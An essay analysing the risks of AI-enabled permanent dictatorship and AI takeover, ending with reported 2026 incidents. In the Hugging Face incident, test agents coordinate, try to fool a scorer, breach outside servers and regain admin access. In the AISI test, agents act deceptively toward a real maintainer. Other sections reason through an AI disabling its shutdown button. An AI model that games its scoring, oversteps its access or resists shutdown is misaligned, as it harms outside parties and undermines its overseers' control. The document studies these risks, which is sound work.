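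The argument begins with the possibility of storing an artificial mind that has learned the views of a constitution's drafters in detail. People could ask it what the drafters would have thought about a new dilemma, which they can't do with a written constitution. Computers can also keep errors from building up by comparing copies and using the majority version. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption, the chance that two or more are corrupted is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance that most are corrupted is about one in a hundred million. Majority voting doesn't help if all the copies share the same flaw from the start.

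Keeping an AI faithful is harder when it has to learn about a changing world. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and consult a fresh copy of the original mind on important decisions. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could ban that argument. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

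Finally, the institution has to defend itself. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk of collapse below about one in 1.4 million. For a human civilisation, the risk from natural disasters alone might be higher than that. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of one in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. They argue that an AI civilisation could keep copies of everything all over the world, with energy sources that don't need sunlight.

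The argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that someone solves the problem of giving AI the intended goals. A dominant regime would need to solve only a fairly easy version of this problem, since human-level AI would be enough and the regime could ban any competing AI. The second is that the regime already has uncontested military and economic dominance, or that most of the world's powers have agreed to set it up. Finnveden and colleagues consider storage and defence solid and are less sure about goals. I'd put more emphasis on dominance, which they assume and which no dictator has come close to achieving. They do point out that a regime needn't become permanent at once. It could secure itself for a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few centuries.

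### Atrocity, permanent misrule and extinction

Mass atrocity, permanent misrule and extinction can occur separately, though people who warn about AI dictatorship often treat them as one outcome. Mao's government was responsible for about 65 million deaths, by the estimates Caplan uses, yet China began to change within a few years of his death. Permanent misrule could involve hardly any violence, for example if drugs or genetic engineering made people docile enough to want whatever the government wanted. Extinction is different from both. Even under the Khmer Rouge, which had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime, three quarters of Cambodia's population survived.

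Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The usual reply is that survivors can still hope for something better, which is a good reason to prefer a long tyranny to extinction. That reason is weaker if the tyranny really is permanent, because then the hope is false. But nobody living under a regime could know that it was permanent, so the reply is still mostly convincing in practice.

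### From narrow control to extinction

A ruler who depends on workers and soldiers has to keep most of them alive. If machines do the work, he no longer has to, but that alone gives him no reason to kill anyone. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant regime could replace its entire population with loyal AI, and call this "wildly beyond the requirements for stability". So the ruler would need another motive, such as hatred of nearly everybody or a use for the land and energy people take up.

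Readers of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) debated such motives on the forum LessWrong. One thought it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have physically replaced anyone he liked. Another answered that, beyond physical comfort, most of what people want involves other people, whether love or "everyone cowering in fear". The defender of the first view expected AI companions to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones, so that an uncaring dictator might not miss people. That may be right, but killing the last few percent would mean killing his own favourites, which very few tyrants have wanted to do.

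A ruler could also destroy everyone by mistake. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler declared war on the United States. Caplan blames such mistakes on the concentration of power, which lets one man's quirks decide the fate of millions, and on subordinates' fear of bringing bad news. AI advisers wouldn't fear prison, but a ruler who rewarded welcome answers might train them to flatter him. Still, humanity can survive most blunders, even enormous ones. The Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people without threatening the species. An error that killed everyone would have to be worldwide and irreversible, such as the release of an engineered disease, and a world ruler is better placed than anyone to make such an error.

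In the last route, the AI is secretly misaligned and ends up keeping the power for itself, a danger that coup plotters also face. This seems the most plausible of the three because it requires neither a murderous ruler nor a freak blunder. But permanent human rule requires AI that reliably keeps the ruler's goals, so an estimate of the dangers of dictatorship should not count both permanent rule and an AI takeover in the same future.

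### What a ruler might leave to everyone else

A more hopeful argument is that even a selfish ruler could satisfy his own wants and leave plenty for everyone else. In a toy model, let *x* be the share of the world's wealth he keeps, and suppose he maximises log *x* + 0.01 log(1 − *x*). Each doubling of his own wealth then pleases him equally, and a doubling of everyone else's pleases him a hundredth as much. He keeps about 99%. If AI had made the economy a thousand times larger, the remaining 1% would be about ten times what the whole world produces today. Davidson also argues that many cruel people are cruel because it gets them something, and that someone who already has everything has less to gain from cruelty.

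The model depends on that 0.01. If it were zero, everyone else would get nothing, because a ruler with diminishing returns still prefers more to less. The model also covers only wealth, and many tyrants have cared more about how other people live. For example, 99% of the goods would not satisfy a ruler who wants everybody to follow his religion.

Bargaining might protect people whom a would-be ruler doesn't care about, but only before he wins, while they still have something to offer. Several powers could agree in advance to split the future, especially if they want different things. One might want its own homeland, for example, and another the resources of distant space. But nobody can trust the promises of someone who is about to become all-powerful. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that the parties could jointly design AI systems around the compromise and give them the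 military means to enforce it.

One LessWrong commenter hoped that dictators would lose interest in distant parts of space, since few people have strong preferences about other galaxies. Another replied that a power-seeker would want all reachable matter for himself. A ruler who wanted permanent rule would also have a reason to interfere with space settlers, because those beyond his reach could build a rival civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues list unauthorised space travel among the few things a dominant regime might need to prevent.

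### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than a takeover by a person. His starting point is that the AI models of early 2025 struck him as more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He thinks this is because evolution often rewarded selfishness, whereas developers try to reward only good behaviour and can monitor an AI far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

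But an average AI or person doesn't take over, so Davidson compares the ones that would. In that comparison, the wide uncertainty about AI values counts against AI. Suppose human values average 0 on some moral scale and AI values average 1, but AI values vary twice as much (normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 2). If only those below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.1, even though the AIs' overall average is higher.

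Davidson thinks a picture like this is misleading, because seizing power is mainly evidence that an AI won't accept human correction, and weaker evidence of what it would do with the world afterwards. An AI could have learned decent aims without learning restraint. The people who might seize power are likely to be unusually narcissistic or ruthless, and people can be sadistic or vengeful in ways that an AI with merely strange aims would not be. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer catastrophic blunders than a human would, which he considers "a very big deal", although a human who took AI advice could avoid them too.

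Several replies dispute the starting point. AI systems sometimes learn a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training, such as spotting rulers instead of tumours. One commenter saw no reason to expect such goals to be kind or even recognisable. On this view, an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to mean extinction, since almost no competent human wants that. Others argued that a capable AI would behave well in training whatever its aims were, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims. Davidson himself worries that future models will train mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done, and only a little on kindness.

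Much of the dispute depends on how hard it is to give AI good values. If it is fairly easy, an AI that took over might well be gentler than the sort of person who would seize power. If it is hard, a human takeover looks better, at least to anyone who gives great weight to survival. I find the case for preferring a human takeover somewhat stronger on extinction and Davidson's case stronger on cruelty, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two risks against each other.

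### A well-meaning ruler

The person who takes over could be kind. She might end war, cure most diseases and have no wish to hurt anyone. But she might also believe, after honest reflection, that artificial minds can't suffer, and order her AI to preserve her principles for ever while billions of these minds do the world's work. A century later, some of her scientists might find good evidence that she was wrong. Nobody would punish them, and she would listen, but if she remained unconvinced, nothing would change.

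In a world of many states, another country might have treated its machines differently, and people could have compared the results. Her AI can't supply that correction, because its job is to keep to her principles. Finnveden and colleagues suggest detecting drift by having an earlier copy of an AI judge a better-informed one. But if the informed copy has learned that the machines suffer, the earlier copy may well report a fault and reset it. The institution would need a way to tell learning from corruption without relying on its founder's opinion, since that opinion is what's in question.

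Replacing her with a kind AI would leave the problem as it was. Davidson's comparison is useful for choosing between two bad outcomes, but it leaves out whether anyone can overrule the ruler, which matters whether the ruler is a person or an AI. Finnveden and colleagues mention an institution that would be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting. Our ruler could set one up and have her AI guard the elections. This would help the machines only if the voters were allowed to decide that question too, even against her wishes.

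## The argument that AI could come to obey no one

A dictator who replaces his soldiers with machines needs the machines to obey him. The argument for AI takeover concludes that very capable machines might end up obeying neither him nor anyone else. It has five premises:

1. Developers will build AI that pursues long-term aims.
2. Training does not reliably determine what those aims are.
3. Most aims give an AI a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
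4. An AI with such reasons could overpower human opposition.
5. Its success would be disastrous for people.

An AI has an aim, as the term is used here, if it chooses actions by how well they bring about some result and changes its plan when circumstances change. A chess program aims to win, though it presumably has no feelings about winning. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI being conscious or hostile to people.

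People who take the argument seriously differ widely in how confident they are in it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes the strong version. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the same case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The best-known cautious version is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%.

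### Tools and agents

Suppose a wholesaler can choose between two AI systems for managing its stock. One recommends orders and waits for a manager to approve them. The other aims to keep the warehouse profitable all year, so when a supplier goes bankrupt on a Sunday night, it finds a replacement and signs the contract itself. A wholesaler that buys the second system will usually make more money, which gives its competitors a reason to buy one too.

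AI is getting better at working alone for long stretches. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent the method that made chatbots usable. In a lecture in Toronto in November, he said that AI systems now do acceptable work on about 40% of a set of freelance jobs that take a person roughly ten hours, up from less than 2% a year earlier (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026).

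The main objection is that AI can remain a tool. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system, and that systems lacking this combination could still transform medicine and science. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect people to stay in charge because organisations adopt new technology slowly and an AI would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. Carlsmith also allowed a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build AI that plans and acts for itself, perhaps because collections of specialised systems would do the work instead.

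This objection shows that developers could stop at building tools, but it gives them little reason to. Aguirre himself expects competition to push them further unless governments intervene. A better reason for doubt is that an AI could spend ten hours on a job without having any long-term aim, or any preference about what happens afterwards. The commercial pressure to build independent AI is clear, but there is much weaker evidence that it will produce AI with aims that outlast the job.

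### What training rewards

Developers have no way to write an aim directly into an AI system. They can train it, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a delivery company trains an AI by rewarding it for every parcel that the company's records show as delivered on time. The AI could earn a high score with at least two aims, to get parcels to customers on time or to make the records show on-time deliveries. While it can't edit the records, both aims lead to the same behaviour, and nobody can tell which one it has. Once it can edit them, an AI with the second aim could record deliveries that never happened.

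Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar supplied energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. An observer who knew only what evolution was "rewarding" would hardly have predicted that invention. MIRI infers that superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

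Present-day models seem to be evidence against MIRI's conclusion, since they are mostly helpful and do roughly what people ask. *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, disputes an argument for that conclusion, that training will probably produce a bad aim because bad aims far outnumber good ones. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same logic, neural networks should almost never work on new data, because far more of the networks that fit the training data would fail on new data than succeed. Since neural networks do work on new data, training evidently isn't a random draw. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that models absorb a wide range of human-like characters from human writing and that later training selects among them. He therefore sees no reason to expect a model that single-mindedly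 pursues some alien goal.

Belrose and Pope's reply is a good answer to the counting argument, but the delivery example doesn't depend on counting. It requires only that an AI aiming for a high score does at least as well in training as one aiming to make deliveries. If the people who assign the scores make mistakes, the AI aiming for a high score will do better. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current training produces models that aim for high scores, and developers who penalise cheating sometimes get models that cheat more cleverly. Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial".

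Carlsmith argues that developers could manage with an AI that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, which they can partly control. This helps the optimists, because an AI that would never seek power in any conceivable situation may be extremely hard to build. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The good behaviour of today's models supports him and counts against MIRI's near-certainty, but it's weaker evidence about later models that are trained mostly to get results and can do more when nobody is checking.

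### The suspend button

Even a modest aim can give an AI a reason to resist shutdown. MIRI's *AI Alignment* lists two of the standard illustrations in the outline of a talk, an agent that fills a cauldron and an agent with a suspend button. In an example that combines them, the AI scores 1 if the cauldron is full by evening and 0 if it isn't. If nobody presses the button, the AI has a 95% chance of succeeding. But there is a 10% chance that somebody presses it first, which leaves the cauldron empty, so the AI's expected score is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Disabling the button would raise this to 0.95, and a spare bucket might raise it a little further. Survival and property are therefore useful to the AI even though its aim mentions neither.

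But a reason to resist isn't always strong enough to act on. If the AI tries to disable the button and fails, people will certainly press it. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%, because the AI gets 0.9 × 0.95 by behaving. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues more generally that an AI wouldn't rationally attempt a takeover without a realistic chance of success. An AI that cared only about the next hour, or that placed enough weight on following instructions, might not attempt one even with a realistic chance.

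This is reassuring about weak systems but less so about strong ones, because an AI's chance of success grows with its abilities. An AI that obeys because resistance would fail may stop obeying once it is capable enough to succeed, even if its aims have not changed.

Giving the AI good aims would not fully solve this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a setback for an agent whatever its goal, even if that goal is a correctly specified concern for human welfare. An AI that wanted patients to recover, and judged treatments better than doctors did, would expect some patients to die each time a doctor overruled it. So developers need AI that accepts correction even when it expects the correction to be a mistake, and they can't count on good aims alone to produce this.

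### Power and its limits

The usual example of intelligence leading to power is that people decide what happens to chimpanzees, though chimpanzees are stronger. Carlsmith calls the example suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A lone person without tools or education might also fare worse than a chimpanzee in many places, so human power must owe a lot to technology and cooperation.

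BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster. He expects such systems to be able to hack, manipulate people, design new weapons and take over robots.

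Sceptics answer that thinking is only part of getting things done. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is mentioned in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, disputes the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) adds that important experiments take months or years however clever the experimenter. Its simulation also suggests that the cleverest agents lose the largest share of their advantage to mandatory approvals. For example, a human team might need 100 weeks for research and then 10 weeks for a permit, or 110 weeks in total. An AI that does the research 100 times as fast still waits 10 weeks for the permit, so it finishes in 11 weeks, only ten times as fast as the human team.

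Carlsmith lists further limits. An AI's hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of its time, which other AI may have strengthened. An AI that outperforms the best individual may still not outperform a large organisation with good technology. Chip factories cost billions and are hard to hide.

These limits would make a takeover slower and harder, and they are probably the best reason to doubt that a single system could take over if it began with little power. They protect people less if the AI already runs the factories and processes the permits. Requiring an approval delays an AI only while someone outside its influence has to give it, and governments in a hurry may automate the offices that grant approvals.

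The takeover also doesn't require one all-powerful machine, because Carlsmith's argument covers many competing AI systems as well. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) may well be right that no single agent could keep stable control of the whole future, but the argument would still apply. Similarly, chimpanzees don't benefit from the fact that no single person or institution rules the world today.

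### Correcting faults as they appear

Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat AI in much the same way and to prepare society to absorb failures and recover from them. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure in increasingly serious incidents, and that people will contain them. Governments could then pass laws, withdraw products or even agree on worldwide bans. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning.

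Correction works only if faults show up while people can still fix them. Carlsmith suspects that the understanding an AI needs to see the benefits of power is close to the understanding it needs to avoid getting caught. If so, the period of clumsy, obvious attempts could be short or might never happen. In *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but thinks they could be confusing and come when companies are in a hurry. Christiano thinks that if AI development goes ahead quickly, existing risk assessment probably wouldn't detect the loss of control until it was too late, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

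Clear warnings don't guarantee a response. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and reached a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet emissions continued. A safer AI may also cost more or work less well, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage unless everyone adopts it.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that people get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe, since nobody could repair one that had already overpowered humanity. There could be many earlier attempts on systems too weak to do that, but the two sides disagree about how much these would teach. That probably depends on how fast capabilities grow. If they grow over decades, the ordinary way of making technology safe has a fair chance of working. In an intelligence explosion lasting months, engineers might still be studying one model's faults when its much stronger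 successor was already in use.

### What would happen to people

An AI whose aims left out human needs might take over farmland, water and energy and harm people without disliking them, just as builders who flood a valley for a reservoir drown the ants in it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this as the standard view among people who fear superintelligence, who expect that the AI will sooner or later divert resources people need to live.

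*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to dispute this. It argues that powerful agents with different aims often cooperate or avoid each other because both sides lose a lot by fighting, and that misaligned AI would likely do the same with people. The comparison is persuasive when both sides are powerful, but less so if people have nothing to trade and can't do much damage. Carlsmith also considers power-sharing arrangements, but expects misaligned AI with long-term goals to keep trying to enlarge its share.

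Carlsmith and Christiano think an AI takeover would be bad even if humanity survived. Carlsmith put a 95% probability on the claim that it would be an existential catastrophe if nearly everyone permanently and involuntarily lost power. He grants that sharing power with AI might one day be right, but wants people to choose it. Christiano thinks a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

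### How MIRI and Carlsmith differ

MIRI's claim is about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence by current methods, whereas Carlsmith's 5% is his estimate of the chance that a whole sequence of events would take place by 2070, including the invention of the relevant AI. Someone could consistently believe that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and that it probably wouldn't arrive by 2070. Carlsmith's estimate also covers catastrophes short of extinction.

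They still disagree substantially. MIRI expects AI to pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can often add computing power just by connecting more chips. The program AlphaGo Zero started out knowing nothing about the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days, which shows that AI needn't stop at the human level. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play it against itself millions of times. Nobody can practise running a country or developing a drug that way, so the example doesn't show how fast AI would pass the human level in other fields.

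Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such speed. It requires AI that can plan, understands how power would help it carry out its plans, and outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. This makes the argument harder to refute, but it also leaves people more time to respond, which is one reason his estimate is much lower.

### Multiplying the steps

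Carlsmith broke his argument into six claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these estimates gives his probability that all six are true.

| Claim about the period to 2070, given the claims above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
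| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He never treated the original figure as precise. Using low and high probabilities for the claims, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. AI progress since then has made the first two claims much more likely. Treating both as certain and keeping his other four probabilities would give about 10%.

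Yudkowsky has called this way of estimating the "multiple stage fallacy", because it tends to produce numbers that are too low. People hesitate to put any claim above 90%, so each extra claim lowers the total. They also struggle to imagine that the earlier claims have come true when they judge the later ones. For example, suppose you give a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it's hard, three later claims each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it's easy, each has a 10% chance. Each claim taken alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the correct answer is 36.5%, the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. Carlsmith's method avoids this error only if he revised his view at every step to take the earlier claims as true.

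He also counted only catastrophes in which all six claims hold, so he described his result as a lower bound and considered adding a percentage point or two for other catastrophes involving power-seeking AI.

The method can err in the other direction too. A claim such as "nearly all of humanity permanently loses power" may contain several unstated steps, each of which could fail. Carlsmith also worried that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with had come to it because they were already concerned. As a check, he restated the argument as three claims, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This doesn't prove much, since he said he was used to thinking in terms of the original six claims.

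The table is more useful for showing where people disagree than for its final number. MIRI would give the claim about safe versions a probability close to 100%, while Narayanan and Kapoor would probably put both that claim and the one about permanent loss of power far below 40%.

### The slow chief executive

Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In his paper *Control Inversion*, he makes a further argument that would apply even if training went perfectly. He imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, her staff do 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. While she spends an hour in a meeting, they do more than a week's work.

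Her employees can be completely loyal and still find this impossible. In *Import AI 435* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes how they would develop well-meaning ways to work around her. They might guess what she would say, bundle hundreds of decisions into one request, and write summaries that make the sensible choice obvious. After a while, she would sign whatever they sent. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

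According to the summary of *Control Inversion*, meaningful control requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The slow executive still has the formal right to do all five. But she can't understand what she is overriding, and a shutdown would destroy a company that she and everyone else now rely on. Aguirre therefore expects superintelligence to absorb its owners' power instead of adding to it.

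People govern organisations they can't follow in detail. Shareholders may meet once a year, and a minister never reads most of what a ministry produces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that people could keep the authority to set AI systems' objectives and operating limits, and to intervene, without approving each action. An executive too slow to review every decision, for example, would set a budget, forbid certain kinds of business and keep the right to dismiss anyone.

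This would help, but human organisations also have auditors, courts and journalists who work at the same speed as the managers they watch. An AI company would need AI auditors, and people would face the same problem of knowing whether training had made them faithful. The owners could also slow the company down to a speed they can follow, but Aguirre answers that competitors would overtake them. He accepts that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers expanded its abilities gradually and proved mathematically that each system would behave as intended, but says this is nearly the opposite of current practice.

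If Aguirre is right, the race for superintelligence is self-defeating, because winning it would "merely determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world". A dictator who built a superintelligence to rule forever would soon lose power to it. But the argument doesn't rule out a lasting dictatorship, because a ruler could stop at human-level AI, which Finnveden and colleagues think would be enough to sustain one.

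## What tests and incidents show about loss of control

The argument that AI could take over is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. Researchers have tested parts of it, and in 2026 AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into real organisations' computers without permission.

Evidence from tests and incidents can point to failures of very different seriousness. Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to speed up its website, and the agent deletes the customer records. This is an ordinary fault if the agent mistook the records for temporary files, but an unauthorised action if the logs show that it had identified the records as off limits and deleted them anyway. Investigators would need more than a single log to establish that the agent has a lasting unintended aim, such as making the website faster regardless of the damage. They would need to see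 the same behaviour in other tasks, when nobody seems to be watching, and after training meant to remove it. The shop would learn that it had permanently lost control only if it and the developer tried everything they could to stop the agent and failed.

METR wants investigators to determine whether an agent's misbehaviour was a one-off fault or reflects a lasting tendency, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants them to ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour.

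Researchers also disagree about where loss of control begins. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) counts it from when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the stricter definition from this year's International AI Safety Report, which requires that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An AI that escaped its developer's control for a week, until the developer noticed and switched it off, could meet the first definition but not the second.

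### What 19 studies found

Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape control. They started from existing surveys, chiefly the International AI Safety Report, and searched online until August 2025. They preferred studies that had influenced the debate and explicitly addressed loss of control, and they left out most blog posts and most studies of a single model. Striking results attract attention, so this selection probably favours alarming findings, as Uuk and colleagues acknowledge.

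Three of the reviewers separately graded each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote. If a study got the lowest grade on any question, they called its evidence "speculative". If it got mostly middling grades, they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the results supported it. A "highly plausible" rating required mostly good grades. They then combined the ratings for each property, and some studies counted towards more than one property.

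| Property | Studies | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Acting independently towards complex goals | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself to other computers | 2 | Speculative |
| Pursuing a wrong goal that happened to fit its training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in how it is scored | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
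| Understanding what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Deceiving people to get what it is after | 7 | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence. It isn't a probability, so it doesn't mean loss of control is unlikely.

The studies of shutdown show why the grades were mediocre. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models in fictional scenarios that threatened them with shutdown, and some acted to protect themselves. But the scenarios made a harmful act the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models went on to rewrite the program that scored them, without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training didn't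 eliminate it. The study with the best grades, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), is more reassuring, because its models failed tests of how well they understood their own situation.

The review covers models available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier. It also identifies a limit that better experiments may not get around, because the most realistic test of whether an AI would escape is to give it a real chance to, and no responsible researcher would do that with a dangerous model. The two lead authors work at the Future of Life Institute, as Aguirre does, but their cautious verdict is not the one most useful to their employer.

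### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test of their hacking ability. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a known flaw in a program and must break in and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents had instructions to use only that flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

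Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

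The trouble started with tasks that probably had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

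Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they got the flag and disqualify them for cheating. So they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up this check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. It had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were classed as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents, with many in more than one group. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were seeking a passing score. Adrien Carreira, who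 helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents often knew they were breaking the rules. Many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and nearly all of those carried on. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. METR found three to six cases in which an agent thought about alerting a human, but none tried to. About 7% of the records contained entries the agents had faked, all of them small trials of a method for fooling the scorer. METR saw only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide anything from people.

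The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### How the attack ended

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes on the shared system since May, and an internal team noticed some of this that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity took down the shared system. Engineers repaired it, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

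Most of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It announced the attack three days later and reported it to the police, still without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

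OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after an alarm about agents intruding into its own network. Some of these agents ran on a different model and had regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI stopped the tests, and by 23 July its staff had reported shutting down every system that used a model from the research model's family. Six days later they found another version still running.

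Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents resisted being shut down, and the company could stop them once it knew what was happening. But for twelve days after they first reached the internet, it didn't know that it needed to stop them. If technical control requires noticing what a system does, OpenAI lost control of these agents and then regained it. Hugging Face had no technical control over them and could only lock them out.

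### The British tests and Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Four days later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began a hacking test that went wrong in a similar way. AISI's technical paper, which the developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison (2026)), covers 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Cyber Daily reports that these actions occurred in 10 of the attempts, or about 8%, and targeted real people and organisations.

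The test involved seven models, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that Mythos is more prone to such behaviour, though a fair comparison would have to account for how often each model ran. In the most serious sequence, Mythos targeted the maintainer of a real software project, who rejected the code. AISI called it the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

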